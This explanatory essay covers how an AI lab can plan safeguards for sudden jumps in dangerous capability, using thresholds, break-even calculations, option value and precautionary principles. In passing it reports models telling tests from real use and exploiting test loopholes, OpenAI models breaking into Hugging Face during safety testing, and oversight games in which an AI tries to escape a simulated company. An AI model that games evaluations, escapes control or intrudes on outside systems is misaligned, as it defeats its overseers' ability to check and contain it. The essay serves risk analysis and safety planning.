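# Planning AI safeguards for a sudden jump in dangerous capability

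## The decision a lab faces before a training run

A capability jump is an increase in an AI model's abilities that is much larger than its developers expected from earlier models or from earlier stages of the same training run. Jumps worry frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, because some abilities are dangerous, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software or guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on testing for such abilities, points out that a developer can train them into a general-purpose model without meaning to.

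A lab can prepare for a sudden jump in dangerous capability with safeguards, which are any measures that lower the chance or size of harm, such as protecting the model from theft, restricting who uses it or postponing its release. Safeguards cost money, and some take months to build, so the lab has to choose many of them before it knows what kind of model it will have. Governments face a larger version of this problem, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments can entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

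### Training and testing a model

A language model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training and set how strongly the units of a neural network influence one another. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, and can also undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Theft of the weights is therefore a major concern in discussions of safeguards.

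Developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers prepare the resulting "base model" for use by training it further on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. They alternate this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Since the start of 2025, a growing share of gains in capability has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, so a dangerous ability may appear well after pretraining ends.

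During a training run, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, which they can test before training ends. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots and considers the trend across training as well as the versions it might release, according to its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (a developer's account of a model's tests and risks).

A checkpoint can understate the finished model's capability, though. Developers usually shrink the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, as a run proceeds, and Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) warn in *EvoLM* that a copy saved before this process finishes may perform below its potential. Later training stages also add capability. In their experiments, a small model with one billion parameters (individual weights) correctly answered 6 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems if it had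 skipped an intermediate stage of training on mathematical text, and 21 percent if that stage had used a good mixture of text. These figures do not carry over to frontier models, which are vastly larger, but a frontier lab that tests halfway through a run has the same reason to expect further gains.

A capability test is meant to show whether a model can do a specific dangerous task. For weapons, the Carnegie Endowment paper describes an ideal experiment that nobody could run. Capable people without expertise would get basic equipment and access to the model, and would be asked to make and release a weapon. Their results would be compared with those of a group without a model. Researchers can approximate this experiment by using a harmless substitute for the pathogen, but that is expensive. More often they ask the model questions about biology or chemistry, which are deliberately easier than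 the real task. A low score is therefore evidence that the model can't help with the real task, but a high score doesn't establish that it can.

Even the poor score may mislead if the testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do in a test. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers can miss a dangerous ability. Hard tests are also expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, said that a more demanding hacking test would require buying information about secret software flaws, which costs $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

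Developers usually use a new model internally before releasing it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first. According to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, developers increasingly use such models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

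### Three meanings of a sudden jump

Overall performance has tended to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular abilities sometimes improve suddenly. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on government oversight of the most capable models, made this observation early. People can, however, mean quite different events by "a sudden jump".

One kind of jump is a fast change within a single training run, in which a checkpoint from the third week fails a test and a checkpoint from the fifth week passes it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of research on how abilities form during training, ranks unpredictable new abilities among the most significant risks in AI development because a dangerous skill that appears without warning is far harder to contain than one that develops predictably. How much warning the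 lab gets depends partly on how often it tests.

A jump can also be a large gap between one finished model and the next. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found security holes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, but it turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and judged it to be "in a different league". Only a month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The comparison is fair because both models were given the same experiment, but it covers only one kind of task in one piece of software and doesn't show whether the skill arrived abruptly or built up over weeks of training.

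Qi and colleagues saw a gap of this sort under controlled conditions, in models small enough to train many times. With 80 billion tokens (fragments of words) of pretraining, a model with four billion parameters solved 13 percent of a set of mathematics problems, slightly fewer than a model a quarter its size. With 160 billion tokens, the larger model solved 26 percent and the smaller one still solved 14 percent. Both went through the same later stages of training. A lab that tested only the models trained on 80 billion tokens would have concluded that the larger size didn't help.

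Steady progress can cause the same alarm. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* traces the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and finds no leap equal to more than ten years of ordinary progress. The most notable leap, in 2008, equaled four years. Yet programs overtook the best human players during that fairly regular climb. AI could become dangerous in helping people make weapons just as gradually. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests, as one possible danger line, a model that gives a malicious person without deep expertise a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If successive models raised that chance from 4 to 7 to 11 percent, the last would cross the line without a sudden jump.

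A gradual crossing of a danger threshold is not strictly a capability jump, because the trend gave warning. But the safeguards will be just as late if nobody worked out where the threshold was. More frequent tests help catch a sudden change within a training run, and a full round of testing before internal deployment helps catch a gap between models. Preparing for a gradual crossing mainly requires a better idea of which ability is dangerous.

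### Safeguards before measurements

A lab can't test a model until it exists, and by then it can already cause harm. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists the ways this can happen: outsiders may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, or a model that acts on its own may pursue goals its developers never intended, possibly during training.

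METR also points out that a lab can end the risk from public users by withdrawing a model from the public, and the risk from internal use by ending that use. Stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the weights remain worth stealing for as long as the lab keeps them. The lab could delete them. Under the sample commitment in the Carnegie Endowment paper, a developer would not even store a dangerous model that it cannot protect. Few companies would want to delete the product of months of computing, which is a good reason to have the protection ready before training starts.

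Lead time, the time it takes to build a working safeguard, also matters. Strong security for model weights requires many separate practices, and a weakness in one can undo the rest, so a lab cannot put it in place in the days after a worrying test result. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, gives long lead times as a reason to decide before development begins what would call for action.

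In July 2026 some outside testers told Axios that they now had days to study a model, where they used to have weeks. The week before, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that public release is no longer the barrier that matters, because a capable model with bad goals would do its damage during training or internal tests. One break-in isn't enough to show how common such events are, but a safeguard scheduled for release day would have come too late to prevent this one.

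Some safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions from the public, can wait until the public has access to the model. Protection against theft has to work as soon as the weights are worth stealing. The need for judgement continues after release, because developers can train the model further on new data and give it abilities that the original tests didn't cover. *Frontier AI Regulation* also raises this possibility.

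### Four kinds of threshold

A threshold is a line that a developer or regulator draws in advance, beyond which a model needs closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes four kinds:

- A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. It comes closest to what people care about, and it is the hardest to apply, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the risk.
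- A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen, at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards.
- A compute threshold counts the calculations that went into training; the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations. A developer can measure this easily, even in advance, but better methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing.
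- An outcome threshold starts from results that the developer considers intolerable, and asks whether the model would uniquely enable someone to bring them about.

Capability thresholds are the most common type of threshold in companies' own safety policies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends deciding how much risk is acceptable, using that to help choose the capability threshold, and then relying mainly on that threshold when making decisions.

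### One lab, four possible answers

An imaginary lab is about to start its largest training run so far. Its current model fails every test for helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the next one will probably fail them too. Some staff put the chance that the next model will jump past the point where it becomes dangerous at 1 percent, others at 20 percent, and neither group can prove the other wrong. The security team proposes much better protection for the model weights, which would cost a good deal of money and delay the run by a month.

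The month's delay has to come before training to help here. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against postponing only the public release, because development and internal deployment would continue. So the lab is deciding whether to interrupt its work. Before calculating costs and harms, it has to settle what role, if any, the 1 percent and 20 percent figures should play.

The lab could scale its safeguards to the probability of a jump in dangerous capability. Koessler and colleagues cite a provision of the EU AI Act that points in this direction. It requires measures against the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models to be proportionate and to consider "their severity and probability". A 20 percent chance would then justify far more than a 1 percent chance, perhaps the whole security programme rather than a few extra checks. Management would have to resolve the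 staff's disagreement about the probability, or average their estimates, before setting a budget.

The lab could instead set a low threshold and act in full once the probability passes it. Other industries have similar limits, although theirs apply to harm rather than to a jump in capability. According to Koessler and colleagues, American aviation rules allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. If the imaginary lab set its threshold at half a percent, both camps' estimates would exceed it, and they would agree that the lab should act in full.

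A lab that prepares for a sudden jump regardless of its probability would order the security work without consulting either camp. METR comes close to this position when it urges labs to secure their weights before they develop more powerful models. It compares labs with researchers who study dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology, who must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results. METR also asks labs to forecast their models' capabilities better, so it does not treat the probability as useless.

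The lab could instead start the run, wait for a test result and then act. An if-then commitment makes this a promise in advance: if a model reaches a stated capability threshold, then stated safeguards will be in place, and the lab will pause development or release if it needs more time to build them. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, such a promise is attractive because people can agree on it while disagreeing about the probability. Those who expect the dangerous capability soon also expect the safeguards soon, and those who doubt it will ever arrive expect the promise to require little beyond the tests. Because tests are imperfect, the promise can include a safety margin, a gap between the test result that triggers action and the capability that would be dangerous. The imaginary lab would then train on schedule, test its checkpoints, and accept the month's delay only if a result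 fell within the margin.

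## When a small probability justifies a safeguard

The imaginary lab's staff disagree by a factor of twenty about the chance of a jump. Whether the disagreement should change the lab's decision depends on what the safeguard costs and how much harm it would prevent. Economists compare the two with an expected-value calculation, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

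### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability of a dangerous capability jump, L the average loss if the jump comes and the lab has no safeguard, r the fraction of that loss that the safeguard removes, and C the safeguard's cost. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is pL. With it, the lab pays C for certain and the expected loss falls to p(1 − r)L. The safeguard is worth buying if C is less than the reduction in expected loss, which is prL. Dividing both sides by rL gives the rule:

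p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose the lab's security programme costs $50 million, including the month's delay, and halves the loss, so r is 0.5. If a jump would cause a loss of $10 billion, the break-even probability is $50 million divided by $5 billion, or 1 percent. For a loss of $1 trillion, it is 0.01 percent.

| Loss without the safeguard | Break-even probability | Expected saving if p is 1% | Expected saving if p is 20% |
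|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 20% | $2.5 million | $50 million |
| $10 billion | 1% | $50 million | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | $5 billion | $100 billion |

The two camps would disagree about buying the safeguard only if the loss were between $500 million and $10 billion. Both would reject it for a smaller loss and buy it for a larger one. So the staff might do better to argue about the size of the loss than about the probability.

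L is the average harm across everything that might follow a jump. If one jump in ten led to harm, and the harm came to $100 billion, L would be $10 billion. Researchers model specific threats, such as a novice making a pathogen, to estimate how likely and how large the harm would be. C should likewise cover everything people give up, including the benefits users miss during a delay, as well as any risk the delay adds by letting less careful rivals move ahead.

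The decision also depends on whose losses the lab counts. If a model is stolen, its developer might lose some customers and face a lawsuit, while people outside the company bear most of the harm. A lab that counts only its own losses will use a much smaller L, and may reject a safeguard that the public would want it to buy.

### The cost of starting late

The rule so far applies to a safeguard that the lab can put in place immediately. If the safeguard takes six months to build, the jump may come first. Suppose the chance of a jump is 0.5 percent in any month. The chance of no jump is then 0.995 for one month and 0.995⁶, or about 0.970, for six. If the lab starts building today, there is therefore about a 3 percent chance that the jump comes before the safeguard is ready. With a lead time of one year the chance is 5.8 percent, and with two years it is 11.3 percent.

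We can use the same numbers to calculate the cost of delaying the decision. With a $10 billion loss and a safeguard that halves it, each month without the safeguard adds 0.005 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $25 million, in expected harm. After two months, the added harm equals the full cost of the safeguard.

A constant risk of 0.5 percent a month is a simplification, because a jump is more likely when a lab trains a new model than at other times. If most of the risk comes from one big training run planned for the fourth month, a safeguard that takes six months to build will arrive too late for most of it, so the lab has to start building earlier or postpone the run.

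### Keeping the choice open

If a thief steals a lab's model weights, the loss is permanent, because the lab can't make them secret again and the thief can make more copies. Two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate one by the economist Claude Henry, found that when a choice is irreversible and better information is on the way, keeping the choice open has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

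Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with a tract of land and two periods. In each period the owner can develop the land or preserve it, but development is permanent. At the start of the second period the owner learns how much each use is worth.

Suppose developed land will be worth $10 million in the second period, while preserved land will be worth either nothing or $16 million, with equal probability. An owner who waits can develop if preservation turns out to be worthless and leave the land alone if it turns out to be worth $16 million, for an average of $13 million. Being able to decide later is worth $3 million more than the $10 million from developing now, so the owner should wait unless developing early would earn more than $3 million in the first period. An analyst who compared only the average values, $8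 million for preserved land and $10 million for developed land, would leave out this gain and recommend developing immediately.

Economists call this $3 million the option value. It is the average value of choosing after learning the facts, minus the value of the choice that looks best on average beforehand. It can be zero but not negative. Fisher stresses that postponing is valuable only because the decision maker expects to learn something by waiting. For the imaginary lab, a month's delay has option value if the month will bring new evidence, perhaps from a small model trained with the same methods. Otherwise, the delay is worth only the protection the security team builds in that time.

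Option value can also count against a safeguard. The OECD points out that a policy's costs can be irreversible too, as with equipment that has only one use. A lab that spends $50 million on special hardware can't recover the money if research soon shows that the danger wasn't real. Waiting a month for that research could save at most $50 million, but with the figures above it adds $25 million in expected harm. Waiting makes sense only if the research has at least an even chance of showing that the safeguard is unnecessary.

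*Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes the option-value meaning of "irreversible" from a second meaning, in which a loss is different in kind from other losses, or even unique. A price may be a poor measure of such a loss, in which case L is uncertain as well as p.

### When the risk estimate is itself in doubt

Suppose the lab's forecasting team produces a careful argument that the chance of a dangerous jump is tiny. The lab still has to consider the chance that the argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula in which X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is not:

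P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

The total risk of a catastrophe has two parts. The first is the risk if the safety argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. The estimate in a safety report covers only the risk if the argument is sound. For example, that estimate might be one in a billion, while a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The second part is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate.

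One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. The error rate for a lab's argument about a model that doesn't exist yet is unknown, but the science behind such an argument is much less settled.

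Suppose the imaginary lab's team argues that the chance of a jump is 0.001 percent. That is below the 0.01 percent break-even point for a $1 trillion loss, so the lab would skip the safeguard. But suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that the argument is wrong, and a 2 percent chance of a jump if it is. Multiplying these gives a 0.1 percent chance of a jump, ten times the break-even point, so the lab should buy the safeguard.

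Doubt can lower or raise an estimate, but it raises one that is already close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher. It has little effect on moderate estimates. Ord and colleagues say it might turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent. This problem therefore matters little for the staff who say 20 percent or 1 percent, but it does matter for anyone who claims that a jump is too unlikely to bother with.

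The formula can also account for the chance that its inventors' method is wrong. Even if that chance is 90 percent, in which case the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists faced a question of this kind during the Second World War. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division of the American atomic bomb project. Bethe recalled that in 1942 his colleague Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction going. The whole atmosphere might then burn. Bethe calculated that this was incredibly unlikely.

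Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later examined the question more thoroughly. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they found no danger even with very generous assumptions about how hot the bomb would get. The air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. They looked for a wide gap between the energy gained and the energy lost, so they didn't need to estimate a probability.

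The famous probability comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Buck reported that Compton would have called off the bomb if the chance of destroying the world had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the wartime analysis contains no such figure and nothing from which to derive one. When asked about the number in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

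Compton may never have given the three-in-a-million figure. Nautilus notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton apparently never tried to correct an article that portrayed him as gambling with humanity's future. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk would have meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting later generations.

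Bethe believed that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The physics behind his confidence was sound, and the bomb test did not ignite the air. But Ord and colleagues describe another calculation from Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, that was badly wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954 predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. The designers made this error even though they understood the general theory and knew the stakes were high.

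### The collider estimates

In 1999, some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary atomic nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists responded with theoretical arguments and with evidence that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars.

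From this evidence, one group calculated that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called this a "safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied that bound by the world's population, then about six billion, and got up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's weakest bound, one in 100,000, gave up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad if the expected number of deaths is the same.

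The physicist who led the first group thought it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population. A bound is not an estimate, and Kent acknowledges that the Moon's survival is compatible with a risk of exactly zero, which the accepted theory implies. But the group had presented the bound as reassuring by itself, even though it allowed for as many as 120 expected deaths. After Kent's criticism, the other group withdrew its reassuring remarks about the numbers and relied on theory.

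Kent then asked what bound would be low enough. Under British guidance on nuclear waste, the acceptable risk of an event that might kill about five people was at most one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to an event that would kill six billion people gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting future generations would lower the limit to about 10⁻²² per year, on Kent's rough assumptions.

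Some people at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European physics laboratory, considered an easier test, which would accept an experiment if it was less likely to end humanity than an asteroid strike, a risk of about one in a billion per year. Kent objected that an existing danger does not excuse adding another. A company that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly defend itself by noting that many more die of natural causes.

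Ord and colleagues used the collider to show how experts can overlook a flaw in an argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. The original safety case missed this, and the collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed it out in 2005. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still reassuring, at below one in a trillion per year.

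A later study of black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider guarded against such mistakes by using several arguments, each covering some of the cases left open if another failed. It argued that any black holes would evaporate. If that was wrong, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced captured black holes with visible effects. If they were both stable and neutral, the long lives of dense stars showed that they could not consume the Earth quickly. But *Probing the Improbable* found the study insufficient by itself, because the possible loss was so large. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the study, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance of an error in the argument.

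An AI lab can copy the layered approach by combining a forecast from smaller models with tests during training and protection that works even if the forecast and tests are wrong. It can also follow Kent's advice to agree on an acceptable risk well before the experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it.

### A Compton figure for AI

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) want researchers to estimate a similar figure for AI, the "Compton constant", which is the probability that humans lose control of a superhuman AI system. They take the name from the wartime story, but they give Compton's figure as less than 3 in 100,000, ten times the number in Buck's article. Horgan gives it as one in three million, about a tenth of Buck's number.

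To show how such an estimate might begin, Engels and colleagues had language models play simple games in which one model oversees another. In one game the overseer judges a debate, and in another it tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company. They estimate that an overseer rated 400 points below the model it oversees, on a chess-style scale of general ability, would succeed 52 percent of the time in the debate game and 9 percent in the escape game. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. They say that the games are simplified and that a serious estimate would require more realistic ones.

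They also give a formula for recurring risks. If every new generation of AI brings the same chance of losing control, the chance of never having lost control shrinks with each generation, just as the lab's chance of avoiding a jump shrinks each month. At 10 percent per generation, it falls below half after seven generations.

Existing estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. Engels and colleagues cite a negligible probability from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and 10 to 20 percent from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The wartime physicists could work from measured properties of nuclei and the known behaviour of hot gas, but a number from oversight games would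 depend on how closely the games resemble real oversight. In the formula of Ord and colleagues, it would therefore be only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the argument behind the estimate is sound.

A rough probability is enough to make a decision if it is far from the break-even point. If the probability is 10 percent, the imaginary lab's $50 million safeguard pays for itself against any loss above $1 billion, and the lab doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 8 or 15 percent.

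### What a country should spend

The same reasoning applies to a country's budget. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States accepted a slowdown that cost about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) to counter a risk of death of around 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years is at least that high, so Jones suggests that an effort of similar size could be worthwhile. This comparison relies on what the country was once willing to give up, which doesn't show that the sacrifice was worthwhile.

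Jones's second calculation avoids that problem. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety measures. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works. Measures that removed only half of that risk would be worth at most $50,000 per person under the break-even rule.

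Jones also built a fuller economic model. In most scenarios, it supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if it gives no weight to the welfare of future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, about 6,000 times the cost of the imaginary lab's security programme.

The answers vary widely with the assumptions. According to *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter by Klement, Jones's recommended spending is still 8.3 percent of GDP a year if the assumed risk is halved, 5.9 percent if mitigation removes 20 percent of the risk instead of half, and 29.5 percent if future generations count. DT Next reports that Jones first thought the question "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics", and describes some of the probabilities used in the work as guesstimates. The effectiveness of the spending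 is just as uncertain, since nobody knows how much risk the first $300 billion would remove. Jones's results are good evidence that current spending could be much too low under ordinary economic assumptions, but they don't show which safeguards a lab should buy.

### Losses without a limit

These calculations all use a single figure for the loss. But a jump might lead to a small disaster or an enormous one, and the enormous ones can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose a $1 billion disaster has a probability of 1 percent, and each tenfold increase in size makes a disaster a hundred times less likely. The $1 billion disaster adds $10 million to the expected loss, the $10 billion disaster adds $1 million and the $100 billion disaster adds $100,000. The total stays below $11.2 million no matter how many larger disasters are included. But if each tenfold increase makes a disaster only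 five times less likely, the same three disasters add $10 million, $20 million and $40 million, and the total grows without limit as larger ones are included.

A distribution has a "fat tail" when the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that people should expect fat tails when they are unsure how a system works. They have little evidence about extreme outcomes, and the uncertainty about the system's basic structure that remains after they have learned from it fattens the tail. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" describes conditions under which the expected loss from catastrophe has no upper limit. Under those conditions, L in the break-even rule is infinite and the break-even probability falls to zero. Under the rule, any safeguard that removes a fixed share of the loss is then worth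 buying at any price, so the rule can't help a lab choose between spending $50 million and $50 billion.

Climate change was Weitzman's main example, but AI seems to fit the description at least as well. Engineers have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how quickly the probabilities fall as outcomes get worse. Weitzman (2009) also argued in *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* that the chance of disaster can be too high to ignore even if nobody can know it objectively, which applies to AI too.

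The economist William Nordhaus (2010) argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the form of the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. Outside those conditions, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works.

Capping the loss makes it finite, but it can still be very large. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion. At that loss, the $50 million safeguard that halves the harm has a break-even probability of about one in 800 million. A critic could object that tiny probabilities of huge losses will then dominate every choice. Anyone who can describe a terrible enough outcome could demand money to prevent it, and a lab that took all such demands seriously would never train a model. Philosophers call this problem "fanaticism".

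Ord and colleagues considered an extreme case, in which nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They replied that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end in disaster, so the two risks cancel out. A lab still needs to think about a capability jump, because people can describe in some detail how a stolen model might help with a cyberattack or a weapon. By the same reasoning, though, the lab should look for huge possible gains as well as huge losses. Kent conceded that a physics experiment might have a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives. The same might be true of a new AI model.

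Kent also doubted that strict standards would stop ordinary activity, and wanted specific examples before abandoning the standards. More research before the Brookhaven experiment could have tightened the risk bounds considerably. Requiring more research works better for one physics experiment than for an industry that constantly trains new models, since each model would need its own investigation.

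A lab could ignore all probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a million. This would stop the most far-fetched demands, but the cutoff has to apply to the whole series of decisions the lab makes. Ten thousand decisions that each carry a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe carry a combined chance of about 1 percent. The imaginary lab is arguing about probabilities far above such a cutoff. Someone who distrusts expected-value reasoning at one in 800 million can still accept it at 1 percent, where insurers and engineers use it every day.

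## Precautionary principles and planning without a trusted probability

A lab can use the break-even rule only if it has some idea how probable a jump is. If nobody trusts the estimates, its managers may fall back on "better safe than sorry". Lawyers and philosophers have tried for decades to turn that motto into a usable rule, called a precautionary principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, they were reacting partly to cases such as asbestos, in which regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had yet proved that asbestos caused lung disease. By the time regulators had proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

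### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

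Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone who takes no precautions at all still complies with this kind of rule, as long as they don't justify their inaction by appealing to uncertainty. The imaginary lab's managers could not reject the $50 million security programme because the staff had failed to prove that a jump was coming. They could still reject it as poor value, but to show that, they would again need the probability of a jump.

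About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version in 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically" and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It doesn't require the harm to be serious or the precautions to be cost-effective.

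Under the Wingspread version, the lab would have to show that its training run was safe enough, rather than the security team having to show that it was dangerous. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means meeting some agreed standard of evidence, not proving safety with absolute certainty. The rule also gives companies a reason to investigate possible harm, whereas they would have a reason not to if they could carry on until somebody else proved it.

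Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak versions as sensible and attacks only the strong ones. Other critics call the weak versions trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking a precaution. Steel (2014), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, disagrees, because even a weak version rules out any decision rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. A lab that refuses to consider safeguards until it has a reliable probability uses such a rule.

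### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle. The damage condition describes the harm, the knowledge condition sets how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and the remedy is the action to take. The imaginary lab could write its own version in the same form.

| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
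|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Don't use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if its causes are partly unclear | Take precautions; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | Take precautions, such as stopping the activity |
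| A rule for the imaginary lab | A stolen model helps a novice make a biological weapon | At least a 0.5 percent chance of a jump | Secure the weights before training |

The word "precaution" covers very different measures. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, reducing the harm that does occur, and repairing it afterwards. For the lab, these could mean cancelling the run, protecting the weights, preparing to cut off misusers quickly, or setting money aside for victims. A principle that only requires the lab to "take precautions" doesn't help it choose among them.

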